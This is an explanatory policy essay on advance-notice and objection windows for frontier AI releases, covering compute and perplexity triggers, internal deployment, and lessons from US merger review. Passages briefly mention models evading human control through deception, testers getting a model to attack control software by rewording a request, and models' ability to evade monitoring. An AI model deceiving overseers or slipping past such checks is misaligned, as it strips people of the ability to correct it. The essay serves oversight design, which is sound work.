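# Advance Notice and Objection Windows for More Capable AI: How Waiting Periods Trade Oversight Against Speed

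## How a notice-and-objection rule works

A notice-and-objection rule requires a company to tell a regulator about a planned step and wait a fixed time before taking it. The company may then go ahead unless the regulator has objected within that time, in which case it must stop or change its plans. The best-known example is merger law, which requires firms above a certain size to notify the government of a deal and wait before closing it.

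In AI policy, the planned step is a *capability expansion*, which creates a more capable AI system or puts it to wider use. The filing is the *notice*, and the waiting time is the *window*. An *objection* is the regulator's formal act, within the window, to stop the step, delay it or put conditions on it. The companies concerned are *frontier developers*, the few that train the most capable general-purpose models.

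The case for acting in advance goes back at least to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which describes three problems: dangerous capabilities can emerge in a model without its developer expecting them, a model in wide use is hard to police, and models can spread faster than anyone can recall them. A regulator that first hears of a model after all this has happened has few good options. But waiting delays both the company and everyone who would have used the model, and many of the delayed steps would have done no harm.

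### From reporting afterwards to full approval

Rules that require AI developers to inform a government differ in how much they let the government do before the developer acts. The loosest only require reporting afterwards. Under California's SB 53, for example, a developer has 15 days to report a serious incident, according to a bill analysis for the California Assembly. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*, a guide to current law, explains that SB 53 also makes large developers publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they handle catastrophic risk. Neither requirement gives the state a say before a model goes into use.

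A stricter rule requires notice but no wait. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control arm of the US Commerce Department, proposed that companies report each quarter any very large training run they planned for the next six months. The Institute for Law & AI says the bureau would then send questions, the company would have 30 days to answer, and clarifications would be due within another 7. The company could start training in the meantime. If it planned and began a run between two quarterly deadlines, the notice would arrive after training had started. The proposal grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

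The next type of rule combines notice and a wait with *default-proceed*, meaning that the step may go ahead if the window ends without an objection. American drug law once had such a deadline, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate AI on the model of aviation, traces its origins. In 1937 a drug company shipped a liquid strep medicine after its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was toxic. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse it. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and added clinical trials for effectiveness.

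Under the strictest rule, approval with *default-hold*, the step is barred until the regulator approves it. New medicines now need this kind of approval, and so do new aircraft types, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring it twice for AI, before a large training run and again before deployment.

A single regime can also move through these arrangements in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sketches such a path for training runs. Companies first notify the government, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval, with a separate gate at release. A government that starts with notice alone can learn what the filings look like before it has to judge them.

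In early December 2026, federal review of new models in the United States was voluntary under an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The administration's accord with the frontier labs was also nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Three major bills, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), but none of them is law.

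### The working parts

A rule with a window has seven parts, which come into play in this order:

1. Trigger: the fact that obliges the developer to file, such as the size of a training run or a planned release.
2. Filing: the notice itself, with whatever evidence the rule demands.
3. Clock: the count of days. It usually starts when the regulator accepts the filing as complete. A *clock stop*, such as a request for more information, pauses or restarts it.
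4. Review: what the regulator does with the days.
5. Objection: the act that holds the step back.
6. Default: what happens if the days run out first.
7. Follow-up: duties that continue after the step, such as reporting incidents or showing that the released model matches the one in the notice.

Most rules sort steps into *review tiers*, which range from simply recording a step to requiring full approval. For the lightest tiers, a rule may allow *self-certification*, in which the company formally states that the step complies and can then proceed immediately or after a short window.

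The usual trigger for AI is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold rise, and gives 10²⁶ as the common threshold for extra scrutiny. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach that threshold. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, uses the same figure to define a frontier model, and counts compute from later "substantial modification" as well as the original training run.

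The rule counts operations as a proxy for what a model can do, because a developer knows its compute budget before training starts, while nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists. The proxy relies on *scaling laws*, the observed regularities by which more compute and more data yield better performance. Caputo (2025) notes that these laws let a regulator roughly predict a model's capabilities from its inputs, but ties this to the years when progress came mainly from scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Better data and better algorithms can also produce a leading model, as Anderljung and colleagues warned, so a FLOP threshold can miss models that it should cover.

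A trigger can also be based directly on capabilities, though this requires more work in advance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes how such a scheme would apply to an invented developer called Unicorn. Unicorn files a framework that lists its tests for each kind of risk and the capability levels at which it must add safeguards or notify the government. The regulator checks the framework against minimum standards, and one named officer is accountable for it.

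The review centers on the *dangerous-capability evaluation*, which tests whether a model can do a specific harmful thing. Anderljung and colleagues gave examples such as helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting a catastrophic cyberattack, and evading human control through deception. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, runs these tests. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This affects the result because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still contain the answer, and a determined user may find a way to extract it.

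### Thirty days at an invented company

Suppose a developer called Tamarack has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and wants to sell access to it online. Suppose also that a rule covers the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule sets a window of 30 calendar days with default-proceed, meaning Tamarack may release the model if the regulator does not object in that time. Ordinary questions from the regulator do not pause the window.

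On day 0 Tamarack files its notice, which contains the compute figure, the results of the company's own evaluations, a description of the safeguards and a release plan. Tamarack also gives the regulator access to two versions of the model, one as customers would get it and one without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The regulator accepts the filing as complete that afternoon, and the waiting period begins.

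By day 4 the staff have read the filing and put it in a deeper review tier because this is a new model, not an update. Testing starts on day 6. On day 9 the regulator asks why Tamarack gave the model so few attempts at each hacking task in its own tests. Tamarack answers on day 11 and supplies a longer run. Testing continues until day 19.

If the regulator says nothing, the window closes at the end of day 30, and Tamarack releases the model on day 31. Tamarack must then report serious incidents, and it can't swap in a materially different model under the old notice. Unless the rule requires the regulator to explain its silence, neither Tamarack nor anyone else outside the regulator can tell whether the testers found nothing or ran out of time with half the tests undone.

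In the version with an objection, the testers get the unguarded model to break into a copy of a water utility's control software on day 17, a capability Tamarack's own tests had missed. On day 19 they find that simply rewording the request gets the customer version to do it too. On day 20 the regulator objects in writing, setting out the evidence and requiring Tamarack to block this use and show that the block holds up under testing. The model is not released on day 30.

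Tamarack could contest the objection or drop the release, but it decides to fix the problem and files an amended notice on day 34. For the same flaw and the same fix, the length of the delay now depends on whether the rule resumes the clock or restarts it. If the clock resumes with the 10 days that remained, the window closes on day 44 and Tamarack can release on day 45, two weeks later than if there had been no objection. If the amended notice starts a fresh window, release moves to day 65, nearly five weeks later than if there had been no objection.

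The testers' timing matters as much, because if they had needed 35 days to find the weakness, the product would already have been on sale.

### The same window before training, internal use and release

Tamarack's notice concerned a release. The same 30 days would have had a different effect earlier in the model's life.

Before a training run there is no model to test, so the regulator reviews a plan. The plan covers the compute budget, the capabilities the company expects, the security around the *weights* (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), and the points at which the company will stop and evaluate. Such forecasts are unreliable, a difficulty that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges in its own proposal for advance registration of high-risk research plans. The paper claims more modest benefits for registration. It would catch researchers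 who are about to break a restriction by accident, and it would leave deliberate violators with less of an excuse.

Still, only an objection before training keeps the model from existing. This matters a lot if the concern is theft, because, as *Certified Safe* points out, a thief who copies the weights gets a trained model without paying to train it. The wait can also add little delay. Frontier training runs follow long planning, Belfield notes, so a company that files early can spend the window on work it would have done anyway. The industry has accepted the principle of assessing risks this early, at least on paper. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes a promise by sixteen companies to assess risks, "as appropriate, before and during training", though "as appropriate" leaves them a lot of discretion.

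*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not a public release follows. At this stage the regulator has a model to test, but it has no way to see when deployment happens, because the company may only need to give staff a login. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment of this kind among the main obstacles to enforcing any approval scheme.

Waiting matters at this stage largely because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. OpenAI says it already sees "early signs" of this in a policy paper that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reproduces with commentary. A wait before internal deployment delays the next model as well as the current one. Suppose the new model lets a company's researchers work *s* times as fast. A wait of *w*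 days then sets research back by (*s* − 1) × *w* days of work at the old pace. With a 30-day window, that is 15 days if *s* is 1.5 and 60 days if *s* is 3. The company will see this as a loss, while a regulator worried about runaway progress might want the delay.

Lawmakers have begun to write bills for this stage. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment, and would let CAISI require companies to set and keep limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only have CAISI track how AI systems research and develop their successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

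At release the regulator can test the finished product with its safeguards in place, so it has better evidence than at any earlier stage. But it can prevent less, because the weights have existed for weeks or months, when they could have been stolen and the company's staff may have used the model throughout. How much an objection can still achieve depends on the form of release. A company that sells access through its own servers, as Tamarack does, can add safeguards or withdraw the model later. If it posts the weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so the window before release is the regulator's last chance to act. The cost of waiting is also most visible at this stage, because the finished product earns nothing while a competitor's may already be on sale.

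## What triggers a notice and what it must contain

A notice rule needs a trigger that the developer can recognize in advance and the regulator can check. The trigger can be a training run, internal use or a release. Lawmakers usually narrow it with a test based on the model's training compute, its measured abilities or the size of the company. Each of these tests misses some models that lawmakers would have wanted the rule to cover.

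### Notification duties already on the books

The EU, California and New York have all passed laws that require notification. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and companies can sign its voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

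| Duty | Trigger | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52: notify the European Commission | The model meets the systemic-risk condition, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | Without delay, and within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will meet it |
| EU Code of Practice: model report to the EU's AI Office | Putting a systemic-risk model on the market | By the day of market entry; the full report may follow up to 15 business days later if the company files an interim one |
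| California SB 53: public transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Before deployment or at the same time |
| California SB 53: summary of risk assessments on internal use, sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Being a developer of such models with revenue above $500 million | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
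| New York RAISE Act: incident report | A critical safety incident at a developer with revenue above $500 million | Within 72 hours |

None of these duties makes a company wait for an answer. The two weeks in the AI Act are the company's deadline for giving notice, not a waiting period. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks developers to estimate their compute before the main pretraining run begins. The Commission can therefore receive the notice before the model exists, but the company may start the run the same day it sends the notice.

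The contents vary as much as the timing. Article 52 requires only the information that shows the model meets the condition, though the company may add arguments that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Code requires a much more detailed model report, which describes the model, justifies the decision to release it, and documents the risk assessment, the safeguards and any outside evaluators' findings. California's transparency report covers basics such as intended uses and restrictions on use, and large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. Developers can publish all of this at the same time as the model.

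OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would go further by requiring a CAISI evaluation before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block the release, and that the developer could ship if CAISI missed its deadline.

### What a compute threshold misses

California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the European threshold of 10²⁵. A cluster that needs 29 days to reach the Californian threshold passes the European one before the end of the third day.

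The choice between them has become more pressing. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, says McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a 10²⁶ threshold alone can miss strong models. McCandlish added that relying on it had already left an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting site Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, a threshold it expects to catch more of its own models than of its competitors'.

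In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes McCandlish's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. The low figures therefore don't result from omitting that stage. But the disclosure covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov observes in a reply to the post that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed 10²⁶.

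David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold as low as 10²⁵ FLOP would burden small developers and give rich ones an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He puts it about 100 times below the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models. If leading models do cluster around 10²⁷, a 10²⁵ trigger would cover many models well behind them, but if McCandlish's account is typical, the trigger is about right. Outsiders can't settle the matter because developers usually keep these numbers secret, which is a reason to make companies report compute even when no review follows.

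Better algorithms also let more capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold over time. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, so a 10²⁶ threshold would cover the first model but miss an equally capable later one. In 2024, Belfield wrote that this threshold should rise over time so that it would keep covering only a few frontier systems. Growing compute budgets are a reason to raise it, but more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Belfield acknowledged that significant algorithmic improvements or advances in distributed training would make compute-based schemes "much less motivating".

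A revenue test exempts university labs and small start-ups whatever the compute threshold, and Anthropic's proposal already addresses part of Sacks's complaint by applying only to large developers. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a new company with billions in investment and nothing yet on sale falls below the threshold. A revenue test can also only identify who must give notice, so the rule needs some other event to set the filing date.

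### Capability thresholds and perplexity

A threshold on capability itself would avoid the need to guess capability from inputs. OpenAI has asked Congress for such rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory "capability-based" regulation of the handful of well-resourced labs at the frontier.

A trigger based on test results can't produce a notice until there is a model to test. It also gives companies a reason to test late or use weak tests if they would rather not file.

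On November 22, 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put forward a measure that is available earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that labs should compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a text that the model has not seen before has N tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually came up the probabilities p₁ to p_N. Then

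log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as unsure as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Log-perplexity is also the *loss* that pretraining minimizes, so a developer can track it during a run and use scaling laws to forecast roughly where it will end up.

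OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a set of its own internal source code, according to the German explainer *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026), which puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score is equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score in Pachocki's range is equivalent to a choice among about two.

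Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone", according to a post quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The post left the first limit to be set by an industry standard. In the terms of notice rules, the proposal is a default-hold that labs impose on themselves. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* widened the idea to limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as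 confidence in those safeguards grew, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives four OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

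Kaplan also thinks developers could evade a limit on loss with almost no effort by adjusting training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays as useful. A cap on pretraining alone would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments at that stage contributed to some recent incidents.

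The measure is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.56, and only the second appears to have crossed Pachocki's window. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes this distortion, and OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment would be easy. Choosing the test text is harder, because competitors can't run their models on OpenAI's private code.

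Still, perplexity compares fairly well with compute as a basis for a notice rule. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the METR researcher known as Tenobrus, who considers perplexity a better basis than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration comes from getting more out of each operation. But thezvi also notes that OpenAI's curve shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart, so a rule based only on perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

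These faults do more damage in a cap than in a notice trigger. A wrong cap stops a harmless model or permits a dangerous one, whereas a trigger that fires too often adds some paperwork and, if the rule has a window, some days of delay. A regulator can therefore use several imperfect triggers and require a notice when any of them fires. Kaplan suggests tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, alongside loss. These measures would fit such a rule. A developer trying to avoid giving notice would then have to stay below the threshold on every measure.

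### When an old model becomes a new one

Developers often change their models, so a rule also needs to define when a modified model counts as a new one. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and it adds the compute from later training to the original total. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

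The number is easy to apply, but it measures the wrong thing if a little reinforcement learning can transform a model. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 on Anthropic's scale, at nearly equal loss, suggests how much the later stages of training can add. Giving a model new tools or letting it run for days without supervision may require no training. A trigger based on what a change does would catch these cases, but it would also lead to more argument about each one. Regulators in other industries have long experience with tests that sort routine changes from risky ones.

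### A notice before the training run

One argument for the earliest trigger is that it gives testers and governments time to prepare. Belfield argues that testers who know when a run will end can have staff ready and may finish sooner. Governments can also use the time to prepare their cyber defenses and police for what the model might do.

Belfield lists what the notice could contain. The company would give the expected dates and compute for the run. It would describe the training data, including whether it contains biological sequences, since these could give the model abilities useful for weapons. It would also report what it has done against *data poisoning*, the planting of harmful material in the data. Finally, it would state the capability level it expects, whether this comes near any of its own risk thresholds, and how it will watch for surprises during the run.

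The notice would also identify the computing cluster, its owner, its power source and its total capacity. It would describe the security of buildings, staff and networks, perhaps using the five levels defined by the research organization RAND. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 met even the third level, at which it could probably stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee. Finally, the notice would include a test plan that names the internal and outside teams and states their resources and how many weeks they will have. It helps to record the number of weeks months ahead, because testing time is easy to cut as a release date approaches.

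These items are useful largely because a regulator can check them against each other. Suppose a notice declares 10²⁶ FLOP and a run of 60 days on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Those chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, twice the declared figure. The explanation may be innocent, such as a cluster that will be idle half the time, but the regulator can now ask about the discrepancy. Belfield suggests similar checks on the amount of data and the expected capability, which scaling laws relate to compute.

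A company already has nearly everything on the list from planning the run, so its objection that the notice is a burden will be weak. Its objection that the notice exposes secrets will be more serious, because a competitor who knows the dates and the compute can work out roughly what is coming, what it cost and when to launch a competing product. Belfield proposes splitting the filing, so that the public might learn that security meets the company's commitments while the government sees the details.

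A regulator would also want to know about runs that nobody declared. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work. This method suits enormous runs in a few known places, but it will work less well if efficient training makes dangerous capabilities achievable on ordinary clusters, a worry backslashN draws from McCandlish's disclosure.

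### Models that stay inside the company

A rule triggered only by release never applies to a model that the company keeps for itself. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported on November 24 that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest were safe to release.

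机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, identifies three unreleased internal models in Anthropic's own charts, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Pachocki's figures also include an unreleased OpenAI model from November. A rule that required notice only for releases would not have covered Anthropic's August model, which had existed for at least three months when Kaplan published the post.

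The companies agree that danger starts before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability, and describes how the company slowed its work for this reason, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. A release-only trigger also gives a company with a worrying model an incentive to avoid review by keeping it in-house, where it may continue to speed up work on the next model.

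Few rules cover internal use, partly because it has no clear beginning. Engineers test unfinished versions throughout training. A small team may then try the model on real work, and after that every programmer in the company may have it, along with thousands of automated agents. SB 53 requires large developers to review their safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but it does not define the word. If the law requires notice too early, the regulator receives one for every saved version of every experiment, but requiring it only for company-wide use leaves out a model that ten researchers have used for months to design its successor.

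I think this problem is easier than it looks, because at least one company has already drawn such a line for itself. Lehane describes an alignment evaluation that OpenAI's Astra model had to go through "before broader internal deployment". A legislature could require notice at the same point, for example before anyone other than the people who train and test the model uses it, or before the model works on its successor without a person approving each step. The SAFE AI Act's proposed testing before internal use would need a definition of this kind.

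Verification is harder because internal use leaves traces only in the company's own records, and making those records trustworthy would take a lot of work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every computing job with its chip-hours, user, model and purpose, so that outsiders can see how much computing goes to research and how much to serving customers. They concede that a determined company could cheat the basic version of this system. They estimate that additional auditing could reduce the error to about 6%, but someone would still have to decide which jobs count as capabilities research.

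They want to verify a slowdown across a whole company, which is more demanding than enforcing a notice rule. An auditor could catch an undeclared internal deployment by finding a single model running where it should not be. Having people on site would help a lot. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Without such access, the reliability of an internal notice would depend largely on the company's honesty and on employees' willingness to report a false notice.

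### How companies respond to a threshold

Merger law shows what can happen when a notice threshold rises. In 2001 the US Congress suddenly exempted many smaller deals from the duty to notify and wait by raising the threshold to $50 million. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Truth on the Market, 2019) gives the earlier threshold as $15 million, while the summary by the American Economic Association, which published the main study of the change, gives it as $10 million. The exempted deals remained subject to the same competition law, but the companies no longer had to tell anyone in advance.

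The economist Thomas Wollmann used the change as a natural experiment. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared the newly exempt mergers with mergers above $50 million, which companies had to report both before and after. This is a *difference-in-differences* design. It takes the change among newly exempt deals and subtracts the change among deals that stayed reportable:

effect = (exempt after − exempt before) − (reportable after − reportable before)

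The subtraction removes whatever affected all mergers alike, such as a recession or a new administration. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is more believable here because Congress changed the threshold abruptly.

Among newly exempt deals, investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the lighter scrutiny. The notice requirement had evidently been deterring deals that counts of blocked mergers don't include.

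Truth on the Market objected in a headline that the competitive effects "remain hidden". The objection is fair, because more mergers between competitors need not mean worse service or higher prices. Wollmann's later study of dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger*, partly answers it. The study found that exempt mergers in that industry almost completely avoided enforcement because, as Wollmann writes in a plain-language summary, "governments can't block what they don't see." It also found that these mergers increased concentration and reduced the quality of care, as measured by hospitalizations and deaths.

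The antitrust agencies kept the legal power to act against mergers below the threshold but almost stopped using it, so an AI regulator with similar power over models below a threshold will probably use it rarely too. Developers will also do more of whatever the rule exempts, even if nobody sets out to cheat. Kaplan, for example, predicted that a limit on pretraining would drive effort into reinforcement learning. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a company that wants to buy a small competitor loses nothing by staying under the merger threshold, while an AI developer that holds a model below a capability threshold gives up some of the capability it wanted.

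A developer can avoid filing a notice by increasing capability in small steps. Suppose a rule requires a notice whenever a new model scores at least 10 points above the developer's previous one on an agreed index. The regulator has reviewed a model from Tamarack, the invented developer, that scores 150. Tamarack then releases updates that score 156, 162, 168 and 174. Each update gains only 6 points, so Tamarack never files, although the last model scores 24 points above the one the regulator reviewed.

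Under section 801.90 of the federal merger rules, regulators disregard any device that companies use to avoid the filing duty and look at the substance of the deal. A similar rule would help little against Tamarack, because frequent small updates are normal in the industry and nobody could prove that Tamarack was using them to avoid giving notice.

Measuring each model against the last one the regulator reviewed works better. Tamarack must then file at 162, 12 points above the reviewed model, and again at 174. Counting compute cumulatively, as SB 53 does, closes the same gap when a developer repeatedly trains a single model, but not when it trains each new model from scratch with better algorithms and stops at 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

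## How long the window lasts and what extends it

A law may set a 30-day window, but a company can end up waiting much less or much more. The wait depends on when the regulator accepts the filing as complete, which events stop the count of days, and whether the company agrees to keep waiting after the deadline. American regulators have dealt with these questions in merger review for nearly fifty years, under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976.

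The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division run the system. Before the Act, companies often closed troubling deals before either agency could examine them, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. Government lawyers then faced long court cases, and even when they proved that a merger was illegal, judges often would not break up the merged company. Congress wanted the agencies to review each deal while it was still easy to stop.

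### Thirty days, or fifteen

Most merging companies must wait 30 days after filing, and closing early can cost them more than $50,000 a day in penalties. Congress accepted a shorter review of 15 days for sales out of bankruptcy and cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers cash directly to a company's shareholders, because delay does more harm to these deals. A bankrupt business may lose customers and staff every week, and a target's managers can use the extra time to fight off an unwelcome bid.

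Thirty days is enough for a first look at documents the companies mostly already have. It is too short for a full investigation, so the Act allows it to be extended. A legislature setting a window for AI has to decide whether it is for a first look or a full investigation, because a period long enough to read a company's test results may be far too short to repeat the tests. Positions in the American debate over pre-release review have included 90, 30 and 14 days.

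The waiting period starts only when the filing is complete. In most deals both the buyer and the seller must file, so either can delay the start. In a tender offer, the buyer's filing alone starts the waiting period, because otherwise a target could block the bid by never filing.

A longer form therefore makes the real wait longer. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a new form that, by the agency's estimate, took companies an average of 68 more hours to prepare. A federal court in Texas struck it down a year later, and the agencies went back to the old one. The form may change again. Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026), a law firm's commentary from August, advised companies to watch for new FTC rules on the form.

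Access to the model will be the hardest part of defining a complete AI filing. The regulator accepted the filing from Tamarack, the invented developer, on the afternoon it arrived. If the regulator had taken ten days to decide that nothing was missing, the 30-day window would have become a 40-day one. A rule can prevent this by giving the regulator a few days to list anything missing and treating the filing as complete if no list arrives.

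Developers also have a reason to file too soon. Merging companies may file before signing a final contract, and they have a year to close once the waiting period ends. This does little harm, because the businesses are usually much the same when the deal closes. But if an AI developer filed halfway through training, the 30-day window could run out while the model was still changing, and the regulator would not have reviewed the finished version. For a release, the clock should start only when the regulator can test a version close to the one customers will get.

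The agencies can also end a merger's waiting period before the 30 days are up. Companies have to ask for this *early termination*, and the FTC publishes the names of those that receive it, so companies that want to keep a deal quiet may prefer to wait. The agencies suspended the practice in February 2021, during a surge in filings, and resumed it in 2025. The title of American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are Almost Back* suggests that the return is not quite complete. The Act's 30-day period did not change during those four years, but thousands of harmless deals took longer to clear.

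### The second request

If the agency handling a deal needs more than 30 days, it can issue a *second request*, which demands further information and documents. It must do so before the first period ends. The companies then can't close until 30 days after both have substantially complied. For a cash tender offer, the extra period is 10 days after the buyer complies. If the agency hasn't acted by the end of the extra period, the companies may close.

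Suppose the agency sends its request on day 30 and the companies need *c* days to comply. The earliest closing date is then

30 + *c* + 30 days after filing.

If they take five months to collect the documents, *c* is about 150 and they can close on day 210. The Act fixes only 60 of those days, and the rest depend on how much the agency asks for and how fast the companies supply it.

The agency can get this extension only once, and any further extension requires a court. Without that limit, a regulator short of time could keep extending the wait by asking more questions. In the Tamarack example, the regulator asked a question on day 9 and had the answer on day 11. Questions did not affect the clock, so the window closed on day 30. If the question had paused the clock, the window would have closed on day 32. If the answer had started a new 30-day period, as in merger review, the window would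 have closed on day 41, eleven days later than it did.

The merger agencies rarely use their extension. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal year 2025, and the law allowed a second request in 1,944 of them. The agencies opened initial investigations into nearly 190 of these (about 9.7%) and issued second requests in 41 (2.1%). According to the FTC, the second-request share has been between 1.6% and 3.0% every year since 2016.

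The low share partly reflects how many cases the agencies can handle. Filings more than doubled, from 1,637 in fiscal 2020 to 3,520 in fiscal 2021, but second requests rose by only about a third, so the share of filings that drew one fell from 3.0% to 1.9%. The agencies had nowhere near twice the staff, so they couldn't suddenly go from about fifty in-depth investigations a year to a hundred, though the extra deals may also have raised fewer concerns than usual.

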